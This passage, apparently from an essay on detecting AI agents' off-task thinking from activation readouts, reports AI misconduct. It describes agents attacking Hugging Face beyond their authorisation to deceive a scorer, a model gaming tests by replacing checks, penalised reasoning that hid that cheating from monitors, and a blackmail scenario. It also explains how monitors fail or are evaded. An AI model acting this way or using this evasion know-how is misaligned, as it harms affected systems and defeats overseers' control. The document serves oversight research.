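The remaining option, which needs no reference runs, is to give an AI judge the user's request and the list of active topics and have it decide which topics don't belong. Colognese's original pipeline also gave the judge the agent's outputs. Without them, a well-written but false account of the work can't influence the verdict. But the judge then has only its general knowledge of programming to explain "credential", and that doesn't include where this project keeps its passwords. If the judge is a version of the same model as the agent, it may also treat the same odd things as normal.

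Nobody seems to have tested such a judge on topic lists, and judges have had mixed results on similar tasks. Naagarajan and Streif had a judge read whole runs and decide whether the agent had failed. It labelled 99% of them failures, and its stated confidence ranked the runs no better than chance (AUROC 0.433). They also cite a study that tried five judges with five prompting strategies on a similar benchmark, and no combination exceeded 0.65. Judges do better on narrow questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI grader decide whether a short description of an activation referred to a test, and it agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 examples. A judge is therefore probably more useful for deciding whether "login" and "password" belong to the same topic than for deciding whether that topic is suspicious.

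For most runs, the best baseline is past runs of the same class. It is also worth comparing each new model version once with an earlier checkpoint, to look for topics that are active everywhere. The before-and-after comparison is useful when an agent opens a web page or a file from outside, and the judge can be used for kinds of task that have no past runs yet.

### Why each new version needs its own counts

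New training can change how often a model thinks about passwords, tests or its own conduct, as the Tylenol example suggests. The readout tool may still work afterward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that an NLA seems to work on other versions of the model it was trained on, although they did not study this carefully. If the tool does still work, an overseer could keep it and only recount how often the model thinks about each topic.

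Changes outside the agent can matter too. Naagarajan and Streif replaced only the model that played the customer, and the score of the detector that compared the text of the runs fell from 0.805 to 0.547, while the activation monitor stayed at about 0.8. This is encouraging for internal readouts, but it is the result of a single substitution in a simple setting. The chain of thought is also text, so an overseer who counts topics in it should be especially careful to recount them when the agent's surroundings change.

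### The "quirky" models

The longest series of tests of baselines built from trusted examples comes from mechanistic anomaly detection, which tries to flag outputs that a model produced in an unusual way. In 2023, the research group EleutherAI trained "quirky" language models that answered as accurately as they could when a question began with "Alice", but followed an unreliable rule that was sometimes right when it began with "Bob". The researchers built a detector using only easy Alice questions, then tested whether it could tell Alice from Bob on hard ones.

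The detector's AUROC averaged 0.95 and was close to 0.99 on the question sets where the models had become strongly quirky.

But every trusted question contained the name "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob", so a detector could score perfectly from the name alone, whatever the model was doing with the question. To remove this shortcut, the group made up 16 names to stand for Alice and 16 to stand for Bob, and used different names in the trusted and test questions. Detection then got worse or stayed the same on every set of questions except one on modular arithmetic.

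Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) report fuller results in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on questions about arithmetic, city populations, the sentiment of a text and several other subjects, then tested many kinds of detector. The best detector trained only on trusted examples averaged 0.852 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama, the more capable model.

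The averages hide very large differences between subjects and models. On arithmetic, most detectors did well with both models. On city populations, they averaged 0.909 with Mistral but 0.494 with Llama, which is no better than guessing. On sentiment, they were close to guessing with both. Llama had failed to learn the quirk on some subjects, which left detectors little to find, but it had learned the quirk for populations and sentiment. An overseer who had tested the method only on arithmetic, or only on Mistral, would have had no warning of this.

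One of the detectors was close to a count of off-task topics. It recorded which sparse-autoencoder features were active on the trusted questions, then scored each new question by how many other features it activated. On Llama, this count averaged 0.737, against 0.741 for a standard statistical distance that used the whole activation. The two methods succeeded and failed on nearly the same subjects and layers, with a correlation of 0.99. So for this purpose, reducing an activation to a list of its new features loses very little. The count still fails where the activations themselves don't separate the two kinds of question, and nobody checked whether the new features had labels that a reviewer could have understood.

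A reference set can be misleading even when every example in it is honest, as the science questions show. More than 99% of the easy questions happened to have the answer "true", and more than 99% of the hard ones "false". A detector that used the easy questions as its baseline would have flagged nearly all the hard ones as abnormal, no matter who they were addressed to. The same could happen if an overseer collected reference runs from simple bug fixes and used them to judge difficult ones, where honest agents read more files, try more things and probably think about more subjects.

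Detectors did better when they could also examine the test questions as a batch, without being told which were anomalous. The best average then rose to 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. A fault that recurs in the same form produces a cluster, which is easier to find than a single odd case. An overseer could therefore analyse each week's runs together as well as scoring them one at a time, although a weekly analysis may catch a stolen password too late. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such methods may be useful where little is at stake, but need to improve before anyone relies on them where a miss would be serious.

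*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a later method that doesn't compare activations. It makes many small random changes to a model's weights and records how each change affects the model's performance on a new input and on a set of trusted inputs. If performance on the new input rises and falls with performance on the trusted ones, the model is probably handling them all with the same internal machinery. If it varies independently, something unusual is going on. The method detected several kinds of backdoor (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) in language models with an AUROC of at least 0.98, including in models whose activations had been disguised to look normal. This is a strong result, but a backdoor is a sharper break from normal processing than an agent's change of purpose is likely to be, and a reviewer can't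 tell from the anomaly score what the model was thinking about.

### Test runs as a reference

Developers have thousands of runs from safety tests and coding benchmarks, with known tasks and reviewed outcomes, but using them as the baseline is difficult because models often recognise tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured this recognition in Claude Opus 4.6 by applying an NLA to 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript. They counted the whole transcript as aware if the NLA's text for any of the 50 tokens referred to a test. The table combines their figure for coding sessions with the others in Anthropic's summary of the work.

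| Runs | Share with signs of evaluation awareness |
|---|---|
| Problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Tests of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Anthropic's own sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code | 4% |
| Real conversations on claude.ai, from users who allowed their use in training | Under 1% |

In the destructive-action tests, the model never mentioned its suspicion. The NLA rate was above 5% in ten of the 16 evaluations examined, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote that it might be in a test. An overseer who read only the chain of thought would have seen no sign of suspicion in those seven.

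Thoughts about being tested would score 1.9 bits if the overseer used SWE-bench as the baseline, and 4.6 bits if it used the Claude Code sessions. With the SWE-bench baseline, an agent that wrongly suspected a test while working on a customer's live system would look fairly ordinary. The overseer would want to know about that suspicion, because a model may behave differently when it thinks nothing is real, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in the blackmail scenario.

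The percentages are rough. The 4% is two sessions out of 50, so the true rate could be below 1% or above 10%. Both sessions were conversations about designing evaluations, so the topic was part of the task, and the discount for text the agent had read would probably have removed them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also acknowledge that the rule that any one of 50 tokens is enough is arbitrary. They recommend using the measure to compare sets of runs, and don't claim that a 20% rate means the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time.

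Results for the J-lens score for "fictional" and "simulation" were similar but less uniform. Twelve of the same 16 evaluations scored higher than the Claude Code sessions, and ten scored higher than ordinary Claude conversations. The rest did not, so some tests may be realistic enough to use. The researchers also had Claude rewrite the prompts from eleven evaluations to resemble real requests. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry problem became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The J-lens score fell on all eleven, clearly on eight, and the NLA rate fell or stayed the same. An overseer who has to start from test runs should at least rewrite the prompts this way, then replace the test runs with real ones as those accumulate.

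Test runs can also make a detector look better than it is. Most examples of an agent misbehaving come from staged scenarios, while harmless runs are easiest to collect from real use. A detector that separates the two groups may have learned to recognise staged scenarios, just as the early detectors could have learned to recognise the name "Bob". To rule this out, the overseer needs harmless runs from the same staged scenarios, in which the agent could have stolen the password but didn't.

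## How much an alert is worth

The fifth premise is that an alert should change what the overseer believes and does. How much the overseer should trust an alert depends on how common harmful runs are. They are presumably very rare, so a detector can catch most of them and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alert.

### Base rates

Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs a month and 10 of those runs are harmful. A detector that flags 80% of the harmful runs and 5% of the harmless ones would catch 8 of the 10, but it would also flag about 5,000 harmless runs, so only about one alert in 626 would be right. At ten minutes per alert, a reviewer would need about 830 hours to check them all.

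If the false-positive rate falls to 0.1% and the detector still catches 80% of true cases, it raises about 108 alerts, of which 8 are correct, or about one in 13 or 14. Reviewing them all takes 18 hours.

The likelihood ratio measures how much an alert should change the overseer's mind. It compares how often harmful and harmless runs raise an alert:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(\text{alert} \mid \text{harmful})}{P(\text{alert} \mid \text{harmless})}$$

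After an alert, the overseer multiplies the odds that a run is harmful by the likelihood ratio. Before any alert, the odds are 10 to 99,990, or about 1 to 10,000. With a false-positive rate of 5%, the ratio is 0.80/0.05 = 16 and the odds after an alert are about 1 to 625, so harm is far more likely than before but still very unlikely. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the ratio is 800 and the odds are about 1 to 12.5.

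| False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 | 8 | 5,000 | 0.16% |
| 1% | 80 | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 800 | 8 | 100 | 7.4% |
| 0.01% | 8,000 | 8 | 10 | 44% |

The figures in the lower rows are optimistic, because a stricter threshold usually misses more harmful runs. Even so, reducing false positives raises the share of alerts that are right much more than catching the last few harmful runs does. If the detector in the top row caught all ten harmful runs, only 0.2% of its alerts would be right.

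The figure of 10 harmful runs in 100,000 is invented, and nobody knows the real one. The likelihood ratio doesn't depend on it, so an overseer can apply the same ratio to different starting odds of harm. Those odds should be higher for an agent that can reach customers' passwords and an outside network than for one that can only edit a date parser.

This problem can be hard to see in test results, because researchers often test a detector on equal numbers of good and bad runs. The detector that Li and colleagues built to predict deception flagged 216 of 250 deceptive runs and 48 of 250 honest ones, so 82% of its alerts were right. Its likelihood ratio at that threshold was 4.5. At the same rates, it would flag about 9 of the company's harmful runs and 19,000 of its harmless ones, so fewer than 0.05% of its alerts would be right. Ordinary runs might cause fewer false alarms than Li and colleagues'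 honest runs, in which every agent had met an obstacle that tempted it to lie. But the false alarm rate would have to be far lower before a person could check every alert.

### Why unusual does not mean harmful

Computer security faced the same problem decades ago, with programs that search records of computer activity for signs of an attack. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Stefan Axelsson, 2000) applied this arithmetic to them and concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits such a system more than the ability to recognise attacks. Under the paper's assumptions, a system had to raise fewer than one false alarm per 100,000 events to be useful.

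In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why so few real networks used anomaly detectors when researchers had built so many. Part of their answer was that ordinary network traffic is extremely varied, which makes strange but harmless events common. They also described a semantic gap. A detector reports that something differs from normal, and the person who receives the report has to work out what it means and whether it matters.

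Both problems apply to a list of active topics. In the invented baseline of 2,000 bug fixes, "credential" and "upload" were active together in 1.5% of runs. Suppose "poetry" was active in only 0.1%. Its surprise would be about 10 bits, against 6.1 for the pair. But an agent that steals passwords has no more reason to think about poetry than an honest one, so the likelihood ratio for "poetry" is about 1 and an alert on it is worthless. If the pair was active in 90% of runs that stole passwords, its likelihood ratio would be 60.

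A baseline of ordinary runs gives only the denominator of the likelihood ratio. The numerator is how often the topic is active in harmful runs, and there are very few of those to count. The numerator also varies with the kind of harm, and for sabotage that stays on topic the ratio will be close to 1.

So the overseer has to judge which rare topics a harmful agent would be likely to think about. This loses part of the proposal's appeal, which was that nobody would have to imagine the harm in advance. A reasonable compromise is to give most weight to rare topics with some plausible link to harm, such as credentials, monitoring and deception, and to put the rest in a queue that someone samples occasionally. The semantic gap is still narrower than it was for Sommer and Paxson, because the reviewer receives a word and its position in the run.

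### METR's side-task evaluation

To measure a likelihood ratio, researchers need runs in which they know the agent is doing something besides its assigned task. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, published early results from such runs in January 2026. In its evaluation, SHUSHCAST, an agent receives a main task and an unrelated side task, and tries to complete both without alerting a monitor.

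The monitor is another language model that reads the main task and a transcript of the run, but not the instructions for the side task. It estimates the probability that the agent was pursuing anything it had not been assigned, which is close to what an overseer of off-task thinking would want to know. The six main tasks included looking up an Austrian election result and identifying a molecule. The nine side tasks ranged from counting the fruits in a list to installing software with a known security hole.

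METR set the threshold so that each monitor flagged 5% of the runs in which the agent did only the main task. Against GPT-5, the monitors caught an average of 52% of the successful side tasks without access to the agent's reasoning and 80% with it.

The summary at the top of METR's post still gives an outdated gain of more than 50 points, which matches the earlier figures of 30% and 88%. METR corrected these to 52% and 80% on 23 July 2026. Even the corrected 28-point gap is approximate, because METR had fewer runs with visible reasoning and those runs covered only some of the main tasks. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the catch rate rose only from 72% to 78%, perhaps because METR had summaries of that model's reasoning rather than the full text.

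These catch rates give likelihood ratios of about 10 without the reasoning and 16 with it. In the company's 100,000 runs, the monitors would catch about 5 of the 10 harmful runs without the reasoning and about 8 with it, with about 5,000 false alerts either way. Reading the reasoning would catch several more harmful runs, but each alert would be only slightly more likely to be correct.

In practice the alerts could be worth even less. Counting fruit is harmless, so an alert that METR counted as correct showed only that the agent had done something unassigned. Agents in ordinary use may do that for many innocent reasons.

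METR's transcripts showed that most of the monitors were good at noticing behaviour unrelated to the main task, but often did not consider it suspicious enough to flag the run. In one case, GPT-4o noticed that an agent had run a program that looks for security weaknesses, then reasoned that this might be part of the main task, which was to extract a secret from another model. Even some of the strongest monitors gave innocent explanations for odd actions that METR's researchers thought a person would have questioned. An overseer with a perfect list of off-task topics could make the same mistake, because it would still have to decide whether a topic such as "credential" matters.

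These monitors all read text rather than activations, so the results apply to internal readouts only by analogy. There is some reason to think a readout would help, because GPT-5, when it monitored an agent without seeing its reasoning, tended to miss side tasks that the agent could do mostly in that reasoning. If "fruit" had been active while the agent was supposed to be identifying a molecule, a readout might have revealed it. But nobody seems to have measured how many side tasks a topic readout would catch at a fixed false-positive rate.

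The numbers are also imprecise. Each threshold depended on only about 6 of the 120 harmless runs, and the uncertainty in METR's results spanned about 50 percentage points in the worst cases. METR hadn't trained the agents to do well at the evaluation, and most of them behaved quite suspiciously, so agents with more practice might be harder to catch. Other sabotage evaluations also give agents a hidden second task and measure how often a monitor notices it.

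Some evidence suggests that text monitors can raise few enough alerts for people to check. The trade publication SecurityBrief reports OpenAI's claim that its monitor covered tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months and sent about 1,000 moderately serious cases to human reviewers. That is at most one run in 10,000, and many of the cases came from staff deliberately provoking the model. No real conversation reached the highest severity level.

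We can't tell from a low alert rate how many harmful runs the monitor missed. OpenAI's evidence is that the monitor flagged every interaction employees separately reported. That is reassuring, but employees can report only the problems they notice.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each had to attack a particular program through a specified weakness and retrieve a secret string as proof. They were supposed to work in isolation, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

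Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full chains of thought. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. These agents had worked out what their flags should be, but believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by other means. They hoped to find information at Hugging Face that would help them deceive the scorer, but OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained its flag.

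METR used AI models to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Subject of the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The scorer, such as its source code or how to reach it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Credentials or shared computing infrastructure | 66 |
| Helping the other agents | 21 |

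METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail, but the scorer also dominated the messages and reasoning that its researchers quote.

The agents often recognised that they had left their assigned task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes another as reasoning that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". METR found no case in which an agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of its task.

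A topic alert could have given an overseer almost two days to act before the breach. The subject first came up at about 8:00 UTC on 9 July, when an agent considered asking the others whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials. Another agent found working credentials at about 9:40 the next morning, and the agents first extracted data from a Hugging Face server at about 4:40 on 11 July.

OpenAI similarly claims in its technical report that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible given METR's dates, but METR did not check the claim, and OpenAI was judging its own system when it already knew what the agents had done. OpenAI also says that it used hindsight to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour in its reviews of past runs. It doesn't say how many harmless runs the current monitor would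 have flagged over the same days.

Choosing the topic would have been harder than it looks from the dates. ExploitGym is a hacking test, so "exploit" and "vulnerability" were part of the work, and "credential" would not have been very surprising. Thoughts about the scorer were also partly on-task, because the instructions said an agent would fail if it used a different weakness. "Hugging Face" was more specific, but an overseer would have needed a reason to look for that name.

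The most informative topic was probably the other agents, because an agent working in isolation has little reason to think about a "swarm", "peers" or a "message board". The first messages that METR identified in this test date from about 17:00 on 8 July, about two and a half days before the breach. Agents in an earlier run of the same test had also used a message board in late June, so an overseer who had taken that run as the baseline would have found the topic less surprising.

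Most of this warning time came from the first few agents. Agents that found the message board while the attack was under way joined in very quickly, so an alert about one of them would have left little time to stop it. To benefit from the early warning, OpenAI would have had to stop the whole test because of what a handful of agents were thinking.

Some agents also thought about the attack without taking part. One recognised that another agent was probably uploading malicious files to Hugging Face and decided to stay away. Its active topics would presumably have been much the same as those of the agents that joined. The same problem arose with "leverage" in the blackmail scenario.

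The base rate was also far higher than 1 in 10,000. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents. If the number was 20,000, the 700 attackers were 3.5% of them, and if a detector had caught 80% of the attackers and wrongly flagged 5% of the other agents, about 37% of its alerts would have been correct. Harmful runs can cluster like this because they share a model, a set of tools and a kind of task, and here the agents were also persuading one another. An overseer who gets thirty alerts on one topic from one batch of runs should not treat them as unrelated alerts that each have a 1-in-625 chance of being correct.

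OpenAI received earlier alerts. On 27 June, a security tool detected unusual activity on the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using an improvised message board, but the on-call team advised that the run did not need to stop. A different team had already seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. After an outage in early July, OpenAI paused its cyber tests, made some repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for the response had not understood why the message board mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs.

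This supports those who doubt that we would know what to do with a warning. The alert on 27 June was correct, and the people who investigated it learned roughly what the agents were doing. A readout containing "swarm" would have gone to the same people and might have made the agents' purpose clearer, but the team would still have had to decide whether to stop the run.

Anselm Küsters, of the think tank cep, goes further in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, arguing that chain-of-thought monitoring offers little practical protection because detecting a problem in one run is different from raising useful alerts across millions. He is right that these are different, but OpenAI's coding monitor apparently covered tens of millions of runs and left about 1,000 cases for people to review, so scale alone doesn't make alerts unusable. The June alert suggests that a company also needs to decide beforehand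 how its staff will respond to alerts.

### What to do after an alert

The response that takes the least effort is to have a second reader look at the run. Suppose the second reader at the company with 5,000 alerts a month keeps 90% of the true alerts and 2% of the false ones. That leaves about 107 alerts, of which about 7 are true, which is close to what a single detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would achieve. This works only if the two readers make different mistakes. For example, if a project's settings file makes "credential" active and the second reader also finds the file suspicious, the false alert will remain.

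Aether, a research group, tested a two-stage monitor on coding transcripts from Arnav and colleagues' *CoT Red-Handed* (2025). Aether noticed that the original monitor often quoted incriminating passages but still gave the run a low suspicion score. The group therefore gave a separate judge only the quotations and the coding problem. At a 1% false-positive rate, this raised the catch rate by 12 percentage points over the best original monitor, and by 18 points on the side tasks that were hardest to notice. With a stronger model as the judge, the gains were 27 and 38 points.

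This result fits the METR finding that monitors notice odd behaviour and then excuse it. For a topic detector, the judge could receive the user's request, the flagged words and the text around them. However, Aether's transcripts were short solutions to single coding problems. In a long run, a judge that sees only excerpts may lack the context that makes "credential" innocent, as Aether acknowledges. The judge also can't use a passage that the first reader doesn't select, which is why two of the side tasks remained hard to catch.

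Some alerts will need a human reviewer, who should see the request, where the topic became active, which files the agent had opened and what it did next. If the agent thought about a password and then told the user that it had found one in a shared file, the review can end there. If the agent instead opened a connection to an unfamiliar server, that is a much stronger warning sign than the topic alone.

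A large incident can produce more text than people can read. Most of the Hugging Face transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, and the three investigators had six days at OpenAI. They delegated most of the reading to AI models, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits. METR reports that these models often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and that one did not make clear that an agent's behaviour had been malicious and deceptive. An overseer who uses a model as the second reader should expect it to be somewhat lenient too, and should have people check a sample of the runs it clears.

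Pausing a run can be worthwhile even when the alert is probably false. At odds of 1 to 625 that the alert is real, a pause is worthwhile if it would prevent more than 625 times the harm that a needless pause would do. Stopping a date fix for ten minutes does very little harm, and the theft of a customer database could easily do thousands of times more. But interrupting an agent halfway through moving a live database could cause damage, so the overseer should choose safe stopping points in advance.

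OpenAI has now adopted a rule of this kind. It aims for its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. OpenAI expects the paged staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The team that responded on 27 June let the run continue, but the new rule calls for a pause when staff are in doubt. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds. These rules need a very low false-positive rate, because a company that paused 5,000 runs a month would soon start looking for exceptions.

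An alert can also prompt a search for the same topic in other runs. After the breach, OpenAI searched the reasoning, actions and outputs of millions of past runs. It found that agents in some training runs had increasingly probed their surroundings for unintended ways to complete tasks, and that training had rewarded some of this behaviour, a pattern no single alert could have revealed. OpenAI also stopped all use of the research model that had driven the attack, which would be hard to justify based on one odd topic in one run.

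For such a search, the overseer has to keep the readouts from runs that raised no alert, or enough of each run to recompute them. If "swarm" appears in one agent's activations, the overseer can look for it in every run from the same model and the same batch. The search should include runs whose outcomes people have already reviewed, because a topic chosen after a suspicious case may also be common in harmless ones. If "swarm" is active in a third of the harmless runs, perhaps because the agents were managing groups of servers that engineers call swarms, the original alert was probably worth very little.

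## When a model hides its off-task thoughts or is trained not to have them

The sixth premise is that the signal stays reliable even when the model or its training interferes with it. A model could try to keep a topic out of its own processing. A developer could penalise the model in training whenever it sets off the detector. Training for another purpose could also change the readouts, without anyone meaning to hide anything. Most of the evidence on penalties concerns written reasoning, while the best evidence on suppression comes from the J-lens.

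### Trying not to think about a bridge

Gurnee and colleagues found that telling a Claude model to ignore a concept makes the concept more active than never mentioning it. They compare this with the way people think of a white bear more often when told not to than when told nothing.

A later test in the same work used 40 concepts, 30 famous names and 10 common nouns. The researchers told a Claude model and its base model to copy a fixed sentence without thinking about one of these concepts. Both copied the sentence perfectly every time, so an overseer reading the text would have noticed nothing. But in nearly every trial the concept was among the top five words of the readout at some point, as it was when the models were told to think about it.

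When the forbidden concept was the Golden Gate Bridge, the base model's readout contained "Golden", along with general words such as "thinking". The post-trained model's readout contained "bridge" and also "damn". This was a common pattern across the 40 concepts:

| Model told not to think about the concept | Trials with a word beginning with "fail" | Trials with "damn" |
|---|---|---|
| Post-trained | 93% | 82% |
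| Base | 17% | 30% |

Neither kind of word appeared in either model when it was told to think about the concept. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret the words as the model's appraisal of its own thinking. They call this more speculative than their other findings on self-monitoring, because they haven't shown that the failure to suppress the concept, rather than the instruction itself, causes the words.

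Failure words wouldn't be much use to an overseer in a coding run, where tests fail all the time and "fail" is probably active for that reason. The persistence of the forbidden concept is more useful, because it suggests that a model can't easily clear a topic from its J-space on request, even while it writes innocent text. The experiment with France suggested that hiding a topic from the user may even require the model to keep it active.

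However, the researchers named each concept in the prompt, which can be enough to activate it. An agent hiding "credential" for its own reasons would have no such reminder, so it might suppress the topic more successfully. But it would also need to think about the topic to carry out its plan, whereas these models only had to copy a sentence. Nobody had trained the models to suppress anything, either.

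A model may have less control over the part of its activations outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues report that similar instructions did not change how a model represented a passage there. A detector that uses whole activations, such as the one Li and colleagues built to predict deception, might therefore be harder for a model to evade deliberately, although such a detector can't identify a topic.

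### Penalising the alert

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes the effects of penalising a model for the contents of its chain of thought. Researchers were training a reasoning model to make all the tests pass in partly written software projects, and they used GPT-4o as the monitor. The model often wrote that it was going to cheat, in phrases like "Let's hack", before it subverted a test. A monitor that read this reasoning as well as the actions caught far more cheating than one that saw only the actions.

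The researchers then lowered the model's reward whenever its reasoning set off the monitor. The penalised agent completed more tasks honestly and cheated less often than an agent trained without the penalty, but the monitor missed almost all of the cheating that remained.

In one example, an agent trained without the penalty wrote that it would skip all the tests, then did so. A penalised agent wrote about where a counter called "succession" increased and what value a test expected. Its reasoning briefly mentioned adapting the test but otherwise looked like ordinary debugging. The agent then replaced the test's check with a line that does nothing. Anyone who saw the edit could have caught this, but the monitor could read only the reasoning because OpenAI wanted to isolate the effect of the penalty.

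The penalised agent's reasoning had stayed on topic. Colognese feared that the concepts inside a model would also stay on topic if developers selected against anomalous ones, though he thought this would make some hidden tasks much harder. For example, an agent would struggle to steal a password without representing passwords, but it could still write a date parser that fails on the day the clocks change. The penalty would then leave only the misconduct that a topic detector can't find. The developer would see fewer alerts and might conclude that the model had become honest.

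OpenAI did not report what was active inside the penalised agent. If "cheat" or "fake" was still active while the agent wrote about the counter, an internal readout could have caught what the text monitor missed. But this would only help as long as the developer did not also penalise the agent for what the readout showed. Researchers have defeated monitors that read activations, so a developer can't assume that internal alerts would keep working under such a penalty.

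On the website of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say they expect engineers to respond to an alarm about an AI's thoughts by retraining the AI until it hides them better and the alarms stop, rather than by stopping work. They argue that a mature AI would want different things from its operators and could get more of what it wants by subverting them. The abilities that help it notice useful opportunities in other tasks would also help it notice that opportunity. They think training against the alarm wouldn't change what the AI wants, and that it is far easier to train an AI to fool the monitor than to make it care about what people care about.

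The OpenAI experiment is good evidence that penalizing visible thoughts can teach a model to hide them, but weak evidence for the claim about what a mature AI would want. The coding agent could still earn a reward by rigging a test as long as its reasoning looked innocent, which is enough to explain why it learned to cheat without revealing it in its reasoning.

Developers can also respond to an alarm without penalising thoughts. During training, OpenAI's model found two ways to cheat that worked in nearly all its training environments. Once the team noticed each cheat, they fixed the bug that allowed it, and the cheating rate fell sharply. This kind of fix removes the reward for cheating and gives the model no particular reason to conceal its reasoning. It won't help if the model has a purpose that doesn't depend on a bug, and it takes more work than adding a penalty. A company in a hurry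 may well prefer the penalty, so I think Yudkowsky and Soares are right to worry about what developers will do.

### Keeping the detector out of training

The usual reply is that developers should not train on the detector's output at all. In 2025 OpenAI advised developers not to put strong optimisation pressure on the chain of thought. A company that doesn't want users to see the raw reasoning can show them a summary written by a separate model and leave the original unchanged.

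OpenAI has since made the advice more specific. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports on reinforcement learning guidelines that the company published on 29 September 2026. Under these guidelines, automated graders, which score a model's work during training, should not be able to see its step-by-step reasoning. If the score can't depend on the reasoning, training can't directly reward the model for leaving something out of it. An overseer who counts topics could also keep J-lens and NLA readouts hidden from the graders.

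This rule is easy to break by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines a report in which OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen the chain of thought in some of the training of recent models. OpenAI also gave evidence that this had not damaged monitorability (how well a monitor can tell what a model is doing, for instance from its reasoning). The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

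Training can still favour behaviour that a detector misses, even when no grader sees the detector's output. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that OpenAI runs activation classifiers on every token its monitored models produce, including during reinforcement learning with tools. The classifiers pass possible problems to automated investigators, and serious cases go to staff. This monitoring doesn't itself change the rewards, but staff presumably act on what they learn. The September guidelines also recommend adjusting graders to penalise models that try to exploit their test environments. If staff find most of these attempts through the classifiers, they will correct the ones the classifiers detect, and the rest will keep earning rewards.

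Over many rounds, this could favour misconduct that the classifiers miss. A developer who releases whichever version of a model triggers the fewest alerts would create a similar effect. Both effects should be much weaker than the effect of a penalty applied at every training step, but a developer could avoid them completely only by ignoring the alerts.

One safeguard is to hold back a second reader that has no influence on training or on the choice of model. Suppose a company uses the J-lens every day and saves an NLA for a final check. Before a round of training, the J-lens flags 4% of a fixed set of test runs and the NLA flags 5%. Afterwards, the J-lens flags 0.5% and the NLA still flags 4.8%. The gap suggests that the model's thoughts have changed much less than its J-lens readouts. If both rates had fallen to 0.5%, the company would have better reason to think the off-task topics were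 gone.

This check has two weaknesses. Both tools read the same activations, so a change that hides a topic from one may hide it from the other. The second reader also stops being independent if the company uses it as a training target. If the company sees the 4.8%, retrains the model and checks again until the number is low, it is selecting for models that pass the NLA too. It would need to look for the cause of the alerts instead, and then use another reader for the next check.

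Outside groups might be better placed to keep a reader in reserve, because the developer's staff couldn't consult it whenever they liked. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. One of them, the interpretability company Goodfire, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. Another, Apollo Research, will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers and whether the reasoning behind such subversion would be detectable. These assessors could probably run a secret detector, though the agreements don't set one up.

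### Counterfactual reflection training

Even when detectors are kept out of training, other training can change their readouts. Gurnee and colleagues showed this with counterfactual reflection training, in which a model learns what it would say if someone interrupted its work and asked it to reflect. They hoped this would change what the model thinks when nobody interrupts it.

They applied the method to Claude Haiku 4.5:

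1. The model began ten thousand tasks from its usual training environments, and the researchers cut each one off at a random turn.
2. They added a question at that point, such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. They gave the model twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how its models should behave, and had it write a reflection that applied the relevant ones to the task.
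4. They removed the principles from the prompt and trained the model to produce the reflection. They did not train it on the work that came before.

The researchers then tested the model without asking it to reflect. One test used 27 long transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a bug and secretly created one, and the model had to write a progress report. The other used 100 role-plays in which the system prompt gave the model a professional role and a hidden instruction to deceive, such as exaggerating a client's legal risks to earn higher fees. An AI grader scored each response from 0 for full disclosure to 1 for complete deception.

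| Test | Before training | After training | After training, with ethics words removed from the J-space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on an invented bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Role-plays with a hidden instruction | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

After the training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" were active much more often before the model began its reply. When the researchers removed the directions for these and related words, most of the improvement disappeared on the first test and part of it on the second. So these words helped make the model honest, though on the role-plays other changes evidently mattered too.

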